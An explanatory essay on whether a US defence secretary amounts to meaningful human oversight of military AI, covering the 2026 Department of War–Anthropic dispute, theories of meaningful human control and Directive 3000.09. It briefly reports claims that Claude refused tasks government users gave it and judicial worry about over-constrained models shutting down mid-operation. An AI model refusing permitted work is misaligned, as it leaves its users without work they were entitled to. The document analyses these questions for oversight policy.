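# Whether a politically appointed defence secretary counts as meaningful human oversight of military AI

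## The defence secretary, the chain of command and the 2026 dispute

The United States Secretary of Defense is the civilian head of the defence department and, after the President, the most senior person who can give orders to the armed forces. In September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order authorising a second name for the department, so official papers now often call it the Department of War and its head the Secretary of War. Most democracies have an equivalent office, whose holder is usually called the defence minister. The holder is usually a politician or an ally of the head of government, and the job does not require engineering training.

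Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, suggest targets and, in some weapons, carry out attacks. When critics object, governments tend to reply that humans remain responsible and that the military answers to civilians, who answer to voters. Whether a politically appointed defence secretary provides *meaningful* human oversight depends on what the secretary can do, when, and with how much understanding. A 2026 dispute between the US defence department and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use made the question pressing.

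### How someone becomes defence secretary

Congress set the terms of the defence secretary's office in Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. The President nominates a candidate, the Senate Armed Services Committee holds a hearing, and the full Senate confirms or rejects the nominee by simple majority. The President can then dismiss the secretary at any time without giving a reason, while Congress can remove the secretary only through impeachment.

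The nominee must come from "civilian life". Retired officers must wait seven years, or ten if they left as generals or admirals. Congress has waived the wait three times, for George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. The rule serves civilian control, the principle that elected leaders and their civilian appointees direct the armed forces. It keeps recent commanders out of the post but doesn't require the nominee to have any particular expertise.

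Title 10 contains no technical qualification for the secretary. Congress does require the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who works for the secretary, to have an extensive background in technology, science or engineering. It has therefore placed technical competence a level or two down and left the top job to political judgment. Senators may question a nominee about AI, but the nominee doesn't have to meet any standard. A secretary can therefore lawfully hold the office while knowing little about machine learning and relying on subordinates for technical expertise.

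### From the President to the operator

Operational orders go from the President to the secretary, then to the commander of a combatant command, a headquarters responsible for a region, such as the Middle East, or a function, such as special operations. The commander, a four-star general or admiral, passes orders to subordinate commanders, who pass them through further levels to the operator, the person who launches the drone or releases the weapon. Decisions get narrower at each level. A President decides to use force, a secretary sends forces and approves the broad rules for them, and an officer several levels below picks the building to attack. Most individual attacks don't go to the secretary for approval, because commanders already have delegated authority to order them.

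The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the country's highest-ranking officer and the principal military adviser to the President and the secretary, but Title 10 forbids the Chairman to exercise military command over any of the armed forces. In the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, Congress wanted one officer who could give clear advice on behalf of all the services, without putting a general in command of them all who might rival the civilians. The President may send orders through the Chairman, but the Chairman only relays them. The secretary, a civilian appointee, is therefore the only person between the President and the combatant commander with power to decide anything. If the secretary exercises no judgment about an AI system, no general at the same level can do it instead.

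The secretary also runs the department, including its budgets, policy and contracts. Nearly everything in the 2026 dispute happened on this administrative side, long before any particular attack.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Some have existed for decades, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines sensor data and marks possible targets for analysts. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. If a commander has one minute to review each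 of eighty recommended targets, the commander formally makes eighty decisions, but it is hard to say how much of each decision is the commander's own.

Writers on these systems classify them by a person's position relative to the "loop", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it, as with Phalanx in automatic mode. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. An example would be a munition that circles an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects, with no link back to a controller.

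The labels are useful, but they describe only a person's position relative to one engagement, not what the person knows, how many seconds they have to decide, or whether they have ever refused a recommendation. They also don't cover a defence secretary, who in ordinary operations occupies none of the three positions. A secretary who oversees military AI does so at a higher level, by deciding which systems the forces may buy and field and on what terms.

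### The memo of 9 January 2026

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) is a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior officials and combatant commanders. In it, he directed the department to become an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects to set the pace. One of them develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He wanted the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system does what people intend.

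The dispute arose from an order on the fifth page, where Hegseth wrote that the department must use models without any usage policy that constrains lawful military applications. Commercial AI normally comes with such a policy, which lists things the customer promises not to do with it. Hegseth gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

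Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that the memo also "apparently removed" the requirement that people using autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's 2023 policy on such weapons. The memo's public text does not support this claim. Its six pages mention neither the directive nor "human judgment", and Human Rights Watch cites no passage that removes the requirement. Later reporting also suggests that the requirement remained in force. When Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June ordering an update of the directive, AP still described the 2023 version, including the human judgment standard, as current. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) likewise treated the standard as established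 policy that summer.

The worry behind the claim is easier to defend. Hegseth told his chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and the human-judgment standard is department policy that Congress had not written into law. There is also a classified annex. Liang read the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, and that seems about right. The memo kept the standard but removed the separate limits that vendors had written into their contracts, leaving a rule that the department can rewrite itself.

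### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes Claude, a family of large language models. These systems are trained on very large amounts of text to produce language, and with the right tools they can carry out tasks with little supervision. The fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the department is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company for up to $200 million. Throughout, the terms for military users ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department had not regarded those limits as a danger, and had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility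 clearance with them in place after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance can do. He said that he based the limits on the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department on operations. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called the concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later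 pointed out that it was odd to threaten to label the company a hazard while also treating it as indispensable.

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and "the tremendous leaders I appoint to run our Military". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Human Rights Watch noted that Anthropic's rival OpenAI soon signed a deal that allowed any lawful use.

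Amodei himself had written the day before that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". So nobody disputed that the government decides; the parties disagreed about whether a supplier may withhold its product from two uses. Trump's sentence is still the simplest version of the claim that appointed leaders are the human check on military AI: they decide, and their appointment entitles them to. It does not specify what such a leader would have to know or do for the decision to count as oversight of a machine.

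### The litigation

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law Congress wrote to address sabotage by adversaries. Her order also records what information reaches a defence secretary. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael. Nothing in the file described, even in outline, how Anthropic could technically disable or alter Claude during an operation, and the company showed without rebuttal that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about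 a contract, saying "we are very close here".

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion under the other statute. In April, the three judges who later decided the case refused to suspend the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training, and that Claude had refused tasks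 that government users gave it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

The two accounts of the technology conflict less than the outcomes do, because a company with no remote switch may still have shaped, before delivery, what its model will refuse. It is less clear how much that should worry a secretary, since the one episode of refusals Lin discusses, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for national security users.

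On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

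### Which human, doing what, at which moment

However the full court rules, its decision will concern procurement law, fair process and free speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. That holding settles who is responsible, but not whether anyone is in a position to do the job well. The phrase "a human remains responsible" can cover very different people.

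Human oversight can mean a secretary who signs a policy or contract a year ahead, covering thousands of uses whose details nobody yet knows. It can also mean a combatant commander who decides that a system is fit for a campaign. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, described that task when he told a conference that humans must be confident an AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. Oversight can also mean an operator who has a few seconds to make a decision at a screen. The secretary has the most power of the three but sees the least of any given attack, and nearly the reverse is true of the operator. The human-judgment standard in the 2023 directive refers to "commanders and operators", so it is awkward to cite the secretary as the person who satisfies it.

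Human oversight therefore has to be assessed for each decision. When an AI system contributes to a use of force, the questions are who could have changed what it did, when that person had the chance, and whether they knew enough at that moment to see that a change was needed.

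## Control, judgment, oversight and accountability told apart

Officials who say that a human remains responsible for military AI may mean that someone controls the use of force, that someone judges it, that someone oversees the system, or that someone will answer for the result. A defence secretary might do only one of these things.

Suppose a decision-support system analyses drone footage and phone records, classifies a warehouse as an ammunition store, and recommends a strike on it. An officer with engagement authority, the delegated right to order an attack, approves the recommendation. An aircraft then destroys the warehouse, where families who had fled the fighting were sleeping.

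### One strike, four notions

*Control*, as ethicists and arms-control campaigners use the word, means that humans shape and understand a use of force well enough for it to count as their own. *Judgment* is the weighing a person does before deciding, such as whether a target is really an ammunition store, who is nearby, and whether destroying it is worth the harm. Under the US human-judgment standard, the amount of judgment required depends on context. *Oversight* is supervision by a person who can detect problems with the system and correct or stop it. *Accountability* means having to explain an outcome and bear the consequences, whether or not one controlled it.

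With a few changes to the story, each of the four can occur alone.

On some accounts, control can exist without judgment, oversight or accountability. For example, a commander and a team of engineers spend months narrowing a system until it recommends only rocket launchers that have just fired from open desert, and they test it until they know how it behaves. The officer on duty then approves the next recommendation without reading it. The commander intended and understood the strike, so on these accounts he controlled it. But nobody judged this target or watched the system for faults, and secrecy rules mean that nobody will ever ask him about it.

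Suppose an officer spends an hour reviewing a warehouse that software has proposed as a target, studying the images and weighing the risk to the neighbours. The images are three weeks old, but the software doesn't show dates. She exercises careful judgment but lacks control, because she misunderstands what she is looking at. She isn't providing oversight either, since supervising the software isn't her job. If the force keeps no record of approvals, nobody can hold her accountable.

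An inspector who samples the system's recommendations every morning and can suspend the system exercises oversight. If she finds the stale images the day after the strike and switches the system off, she has overseen it well. But she did not help choose the warehouse as a target, did not consider it beforehand and does not answer for its destruction.

Finally, the minister resigns. He had never heard of the warehouse or the system.

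Governments rely on something like the minister's case when they name the head of a department as the responsible human. This kind of accountability has value because a minister who may have to resign has a reason to be careful about what he allows. But he can be accountable in this way while knowing nothing about the decisions he answers for. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that using AI in value judgments could open a gap in which legal and moral responsibility fall on different people or on nobody. A resignation adds political responsibility to the other two kinds but does not close that gap.

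### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty article on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in papers from 2013 onwards. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with making human control central to the debate. The group wanted international law to require such control over *individual attacks*. That wording matters here because a defence secretary who sets policy for many attacks doesn't obviously control any one of them.

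The word "meaningful" excluded token involvement. In a 2014 briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts, Article 36 described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without them, but their control isn't meaningful. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses the example in *The End of the Loop* (2026) to argue that the US defence department should stop talking about loops.

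States have never agreed on a definition of meaningful human control, though several groups have proposed one. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed a demanding definition, under which a commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate and have a means of aborting quickly.

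Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a less demanding version in 2015. Under it, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, and they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Proper design, testing and training make their control effective. Horowitz and Scharre did not require the ability to stop an attack already under way. DiNapoli thinks they were right to leave this out, because states already use weapons that would fail such a requirement.

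Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, listed the elements of human control as predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment and action, the potential for timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard. Their list treats judgment and accountability as parts of control, which may explain why people so often use the words interchangeably. The minister's resignation would provide some accountability but none of the other elements.

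All these authors had in mind someone close to the weapon, such as a commander, an operator or a user. DiNapoli's own test doesn't depend on position, so a defence secretary could in principle pass it. He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

DiNapoli insists on understanding because control without it can be an illusion. He imagines an analyst who writes a careful prompt and gets back a list of ten priority targets. If the platform's developers don't know how it produces such lists, she controls her input and little else. He adds that the understanding people need varies with their position. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics, but the army would hesitate to give him one whose designers didn't understand how it worked. By the same reasoning, a secretary doesn't need to read code, but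 the mortar example doesn't settle what a secretary does need to understand.

### Tracking and tracing

These definitions list elements without explaining why they make a use of force somebody's own. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain this using John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first condition, because he recognises the reason to go out but can't act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and its operators together as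 a process through which people act, and apply the same two conditions to it.

They call the demand for responsiveness *tracking*. The whole system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change when the facts change. For the warehouse, tracking the facts means that two conditional statements are true:

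- If the building held no ammunition, the system would not classify it as an ammunition store.
- If the building did hold ammunition, the system would classify it as one.

The system must also respond to what the commander cares about. If families moved in and the commander saw that as a reason to hold fire, the system's recommendation would have to change too.

A good record in testing doesn't establish any of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs and seemed never to fail. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting system could similarly learn to identify ammunition stores by the lorries outside at night, pass its tests, and then recommend striking a bakery that loads its lorries at night.

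The reasons that a system tracks must be human reasons, but they need not be the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expressly include those of legislators and policy-makers, so a remote official can have control. If a secretary forbids strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, and the software and the staff reliably apply the ban, then the strikes respond to the secretary's reasons even when the secretary takes no part in them. This control is limited, because a general order covers only circumstances that its author foresaw or that someone lower down can add. Harmful or unlawful orders can also meet the standard for control. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control. The attack is attributable to the commander because she controls the weapon, and she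 is culpable for it.

*Tracing* concerns ownership. At least one human involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. This makes it fair to hold that person responsible.

The name comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who can't control the car when he crashes. We trace his responsibility back to his choice to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a secretary who had no chance to stop the warehouse strike might still be responsible for having fielded the system without asking how old its images could be. Tracing can also lead past one person to others. A pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if he made the checks he could but they didn't make theirs, they may be at fault instead.

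The phrase "in a position to understand" is loose enough to cause trouble. A secretary can summon any engineer in the department, so on a generous reading nearly every secretary satisfies it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more, judging by what they write about generals. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon:

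- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with those of human-operated weapons, and the possible presence of civilians
- its ability to comply with the law of war in that particular place
- how much human supervision the mission may need
- whether the staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software
- how well its operators are trained.

They do not assume that commanders can do all this merely because official procedure requires it. It would be odd to demand evidence of a general's understanding and then assume that a secretary understands because of the office they hold.

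### Whether the same person must know and answer

Tracing requires both knowledge and responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person to have both "at the same time", so a government can't rely on its engineers for the knowledge and its minister for the responsibility. They describe a case in which the programmers know the machine's limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the machine, through lack of training or experience. No single person meets both requirements, so the system is outside meaningful human control.

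The same gap exists if a secretary takes the commanders' place. If the secretary publicly accepts responsibility, while the technical staff know the weak points but do not expect to be held accountable, no single person is in control.

Large organisations do rely on divided knowledge. Pilots don't inspect their own engines, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call that kind of reliance unavoidable. But the mechanic who signs off an engine understands engines and is accountable for the signature. The programmers in their example know the system's limits but aren't accountable for its use, and they haven't conveyed what they know to the people who are.

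A reasonable version of the requirement is that, for each important decision, someone must both know the system's relevant limits and be answerable, though this person can differ from one decision to the next. This goes further than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do, but it fits their examples. A secretary deciding whether to field a system could learn the relevant limits or follow the advice of an official who knows them and is ready to answer for that advice. A secretary who overrules that official needs to know the limits personally, because otherwise no informed person would be answerable for the decision.

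### Four conditions for effective oversight

Tracking and tracing help to decide whether a use of force can be attributed to anyone. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on computer science, philosophy, psychology and law to answer a practical question, whether a supervisor makes a system safer. They define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence its operations or effects. They say its main aim is to reduce risk, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. They consider an overseer effective if and only if four conditions hold.

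*Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a right to raise objections that people routinely ignore. An unattractive option still counts, so a secretary who can halt a programme has causal power even if halting it would be politically very damaging.

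*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the decision one faces. It covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how one could intervene, and what each intervention would do. An overseer may be ignorant of a great deal and still know enough to prevent the harm in question.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job too dull for a normal person to keep their attention on. Sterz and colleagues give monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles as an example of such a job.

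*Fitting intentions* are those that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce risks while giving other legitimate interests their due. Sterz and colleagues worry especially about people who oversee a system they also use for their own work. A personnel manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates has a reason not to correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. A secretary whose job is to field new weapons quickly is in a similar position.

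On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues sum up the theory as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, an official who had no power over an outcome, or no adequate knowledge of it, was not morally responsible for it, even if he sincerely accepts the blame. Under tracing, he may still be morally responsible for an earlier decision that left him in that position.

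Sterz and colleagues deliberately left technical competence out of their four conditions because it matters through its effects on them, above all on knowledge. They still think an overseer without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective. So the question is whether the secretary knew enough for the decision at hand, which the lack of an engineering degree does not settle.

The conditions give four tests of a particular decision by a defence secretary. The warehouse strike shows how an official could fail each one.

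| Test | Term in the theory | How an official could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Causal power | The strike is over before the official hears of it. |
| Access to relevant knowledge | Epistemic access | Nobody has told the official that the images may be weeks old. |
| Capacity to attend and decide | Self-control | Approval of the system is one of forty papers to sign that evening. |
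| Fitting intentions | Fitting intentions | The official has promised a fast rollout and would rather not hear about faults. |

The official has to pass all four for the *same* decision. An official who controls the budget in March and learns of a fault in November does not thereby oversee a strike in June. Passing is also a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues take "effective" to mean effective enough for the context, and they leave open how much is enough. The threshold should presumably be high where mistakes kill people.

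It seems fair to apply the conditions from Sterz and colleagues to a secretary's decision to approve or suspend a system, because that decision influences the system's operations, even though the secretary is far from the machine. Sterz and colleagues were thinking mainly of people who supervise a system directly, and they do not count engineering decisions as oversight, but they write that their conditions are broad enough for many roles between design and use.

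*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts all four conditions and ties them to the design of an overseer's job, drawing on research into what makes work motivating. It also concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. That limit matters more for a defence secretary than for an operator at a screen, because a secretary's interests come from politics and no interface will change them.

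*Don't blame me* (2026) examines the link between power and knowledge. In its experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. These findings describe people's feelings, which may differ from their actual responsibility. The paper also argues that limited knowledge and influence may matter less if human oversight exists mainly to improve performance, but that designers should prioritise knowledge and influence if it exists to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. Oversight of strikes is plainly meant to prevent such outcomes.

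### Control spread across an organisation

So far the search has been for one person in control. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, argued in 2019 that this misdescribes how armed forces work, because control over force is distributed across an organisation. Planners, lawyers, intelligence analysts, commanders and pilots each decide only part of what happens. On this view, one should ask whether the organisation as a whole had meaningful control over the warehouse strike, not just whether the officer who approved it did.

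DiNapoli builds on a later piece by Ekelhof. He thinks humans can exert control as designers and testers, as operators, and as supervisors, and that less involvement in one role calls for more in another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child, whom he has spent years teaching, walk ahead in the park but stays close to a neighbour's child. A thoroughly tested system may likewise need less watching.

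Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, also divide the work among three levels. System architects encode the basic logic, operational commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors keep real-time contact with the system and can override or halt it. They want a continuous record of what the system did and what its operators told it to do. They argue that a commander who has no means to audit a system only watches it. They name no political official at any level.

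Distribution is surely right as a description, and it explains how a secretary could contribute without approving a single strike. But everyone in a chain can rely on somebody else. The testers of the warehouse system assume that an analyst will check the date of each image. The analyst assumes that the testers would not have released software that shows old images. The commander trusts both, and the secretary trusts the commander. Each did part of the work, but nobody controlled the strike. The programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe went wrong in the same way.

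DiNapoli reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, remains uncertain whether human control during development and deployment can compensate for little or none when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They accept that a person can control an attack from a distance in space and time, and they reject the view that a human must always decide close to the moment of each attack. But they deny that existing military procedures are enough to guarantee such control.

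Distributed control looks defensible only if someone makes sure the parts fit together. That person has to know who checks the dates of the images, and be able to stop the programme if nobody does. A defence secretary has the authority to do this or to order it. DiNapoli compares the human in control of an AI system to a conductor, who need not play every instrument. The comparison is a good one, but a conductor can hear when an instrument is out of tune. A secretary who can't tell a good test report from a bad one needs someone close by who can, and who is willing to say so.

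### Green's criticism

Ben Green raises the more basic worry that requirements for human oversight may make things worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. He found that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

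Green argues that if human oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it gives a false sense of security, and agencies can adopt flawed systems that the public would otherwise have resisted. The rule also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line staff who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the city's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose and supplied the technology.

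Green also finds a contradiction in the idea of oversight. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to outperform people, then ask people to check the algorithms' work, which is often harder than doing the work oneself.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have sometimes caught errors, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the mistakes made by a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania. They think oversight shouldn't be dismissed before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective. DiNapoli answers the supposed contradiction by saying that the human and the machine have different jobs. An overseer may only need to notice that the system's images are old, and doesn't have to be better than the system at finding ammunition stores. Green's evidence also comes mostly from courts, police and welfare offices, and it is unclear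 how well it applies to targeting staff, who may have more training but less time.

These replies weaken the claim that oversight fails, but they do less to answer the charge that oversight legitimises bad systems. That charge applies whenever officials point to a human overseer without showing that the person can do the job. A government is open to this charge if it answers every concern about military AI by naming its defence secretary.

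Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so a secretary who approves a system a year in advance isn't exercising it. But his argument still gives a reason to look at the secretary, who is one of the institutional leaders he thinks escape blame too easily. He would replace reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any human check it proposes works. It could not proceed until the justification had received public review and approval. A defence department could write such a justification for a targeting system, but it would be reluctant to publish one. The reviewers would therefore probably need security clearances, and the public would have to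 trust them.

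## What the US directive on autonomous weapons asks of appointees

The US defence department already has a procedure that resembles the institutional oversight Green wants. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires a senior review of certain autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. In each review, a few senior officials must confirm that the people using the weapons will be able to exercise judgment. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the directive in January 2023 to replace a version from 2012. Unlike Green's procedure, the review gives the public no role. Most of the reviewing officials are political appointees, but the defence secretary doesn't take part.

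### A standard for commanders and operators

The directive's main rule, the human-judgment standard, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that "commanders and operators" can exercise an "appropriate" amount of judgment about using force. The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, but it does not define "commander", "human judgment" or "appropriate". A defence secretary is clearly not an operator. The secretary is in the chain of command, but calling a civilian department head a commander would stretch the term, and the directive has a separate list of duties for combatant commanders, who are officers.

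A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The *Defense Primer* adds that judgment means involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A naval commander who studies a stretch of sea, finds no civilian traffic and releases a weapon to hunt enemy boats there for an hour would have exercised judgment in this sense, even though nobody approves the individual attacks.

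The standard still sets some specific requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend, and if it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The services must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. These requirements cover much of what Roff and Moyes wanted from human control, including predictable technology, accurate information and a chance to intervene.

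The directive calls for understanding mostly from people close to the weapon. It also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that "relevant personnel" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. It is unclear whether a defence secretary counts as relevant personnel.

The directive assigns responsibilities under twelve headings, none of them for the secretary, who appears mainly as someone the chief AI officer advises. The secretary still directs the under secretaries who do have duties, and can rewrite the directive. The directive also requires anyone who authorises or directs the use of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This would apply to a secretary who personally authorised an attack, but the directive does not specify what someone at that level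 would have to know about the software.

### No general rule that a human must be in the loop

In June 2026 an unnamed defence official described the directive very differently. The official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that department policy ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also claimed that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

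The directive does not require an operator to approve each target. It sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, which by definition can choose and attack targets by themselves, and this process would be pointless if an operator always had to approve each target. In a note on the Anthropic dispute, the Congressional Research Service (2026) stated that the human-judgment requirement "does not mean that such systems are operating with a human in the loop".

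The official may have meant that some person always decides to activate the weapon. That would be a fair account of the policy, since the research service says that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which can then operate autonomously. But "in the loop" ordinarily means that a person approves each attack, and a reader of the official's statement would expect that. The department may also be stricter in practice than its directive requires. If so, the practice depends on orders that officials can change without changing the directive.

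### Which weapons go to the senior officials

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends first on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The operator can choose a specific group of targets but not a whole class, so a missile sent against a column of tanks that an operator has picked out is semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

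Autonomous weapons need senior review unless the department intends to use them only in certain ways. The directive has four exemptions, the first of which covers semi-autonomous weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment
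- weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, under the same two restrictions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

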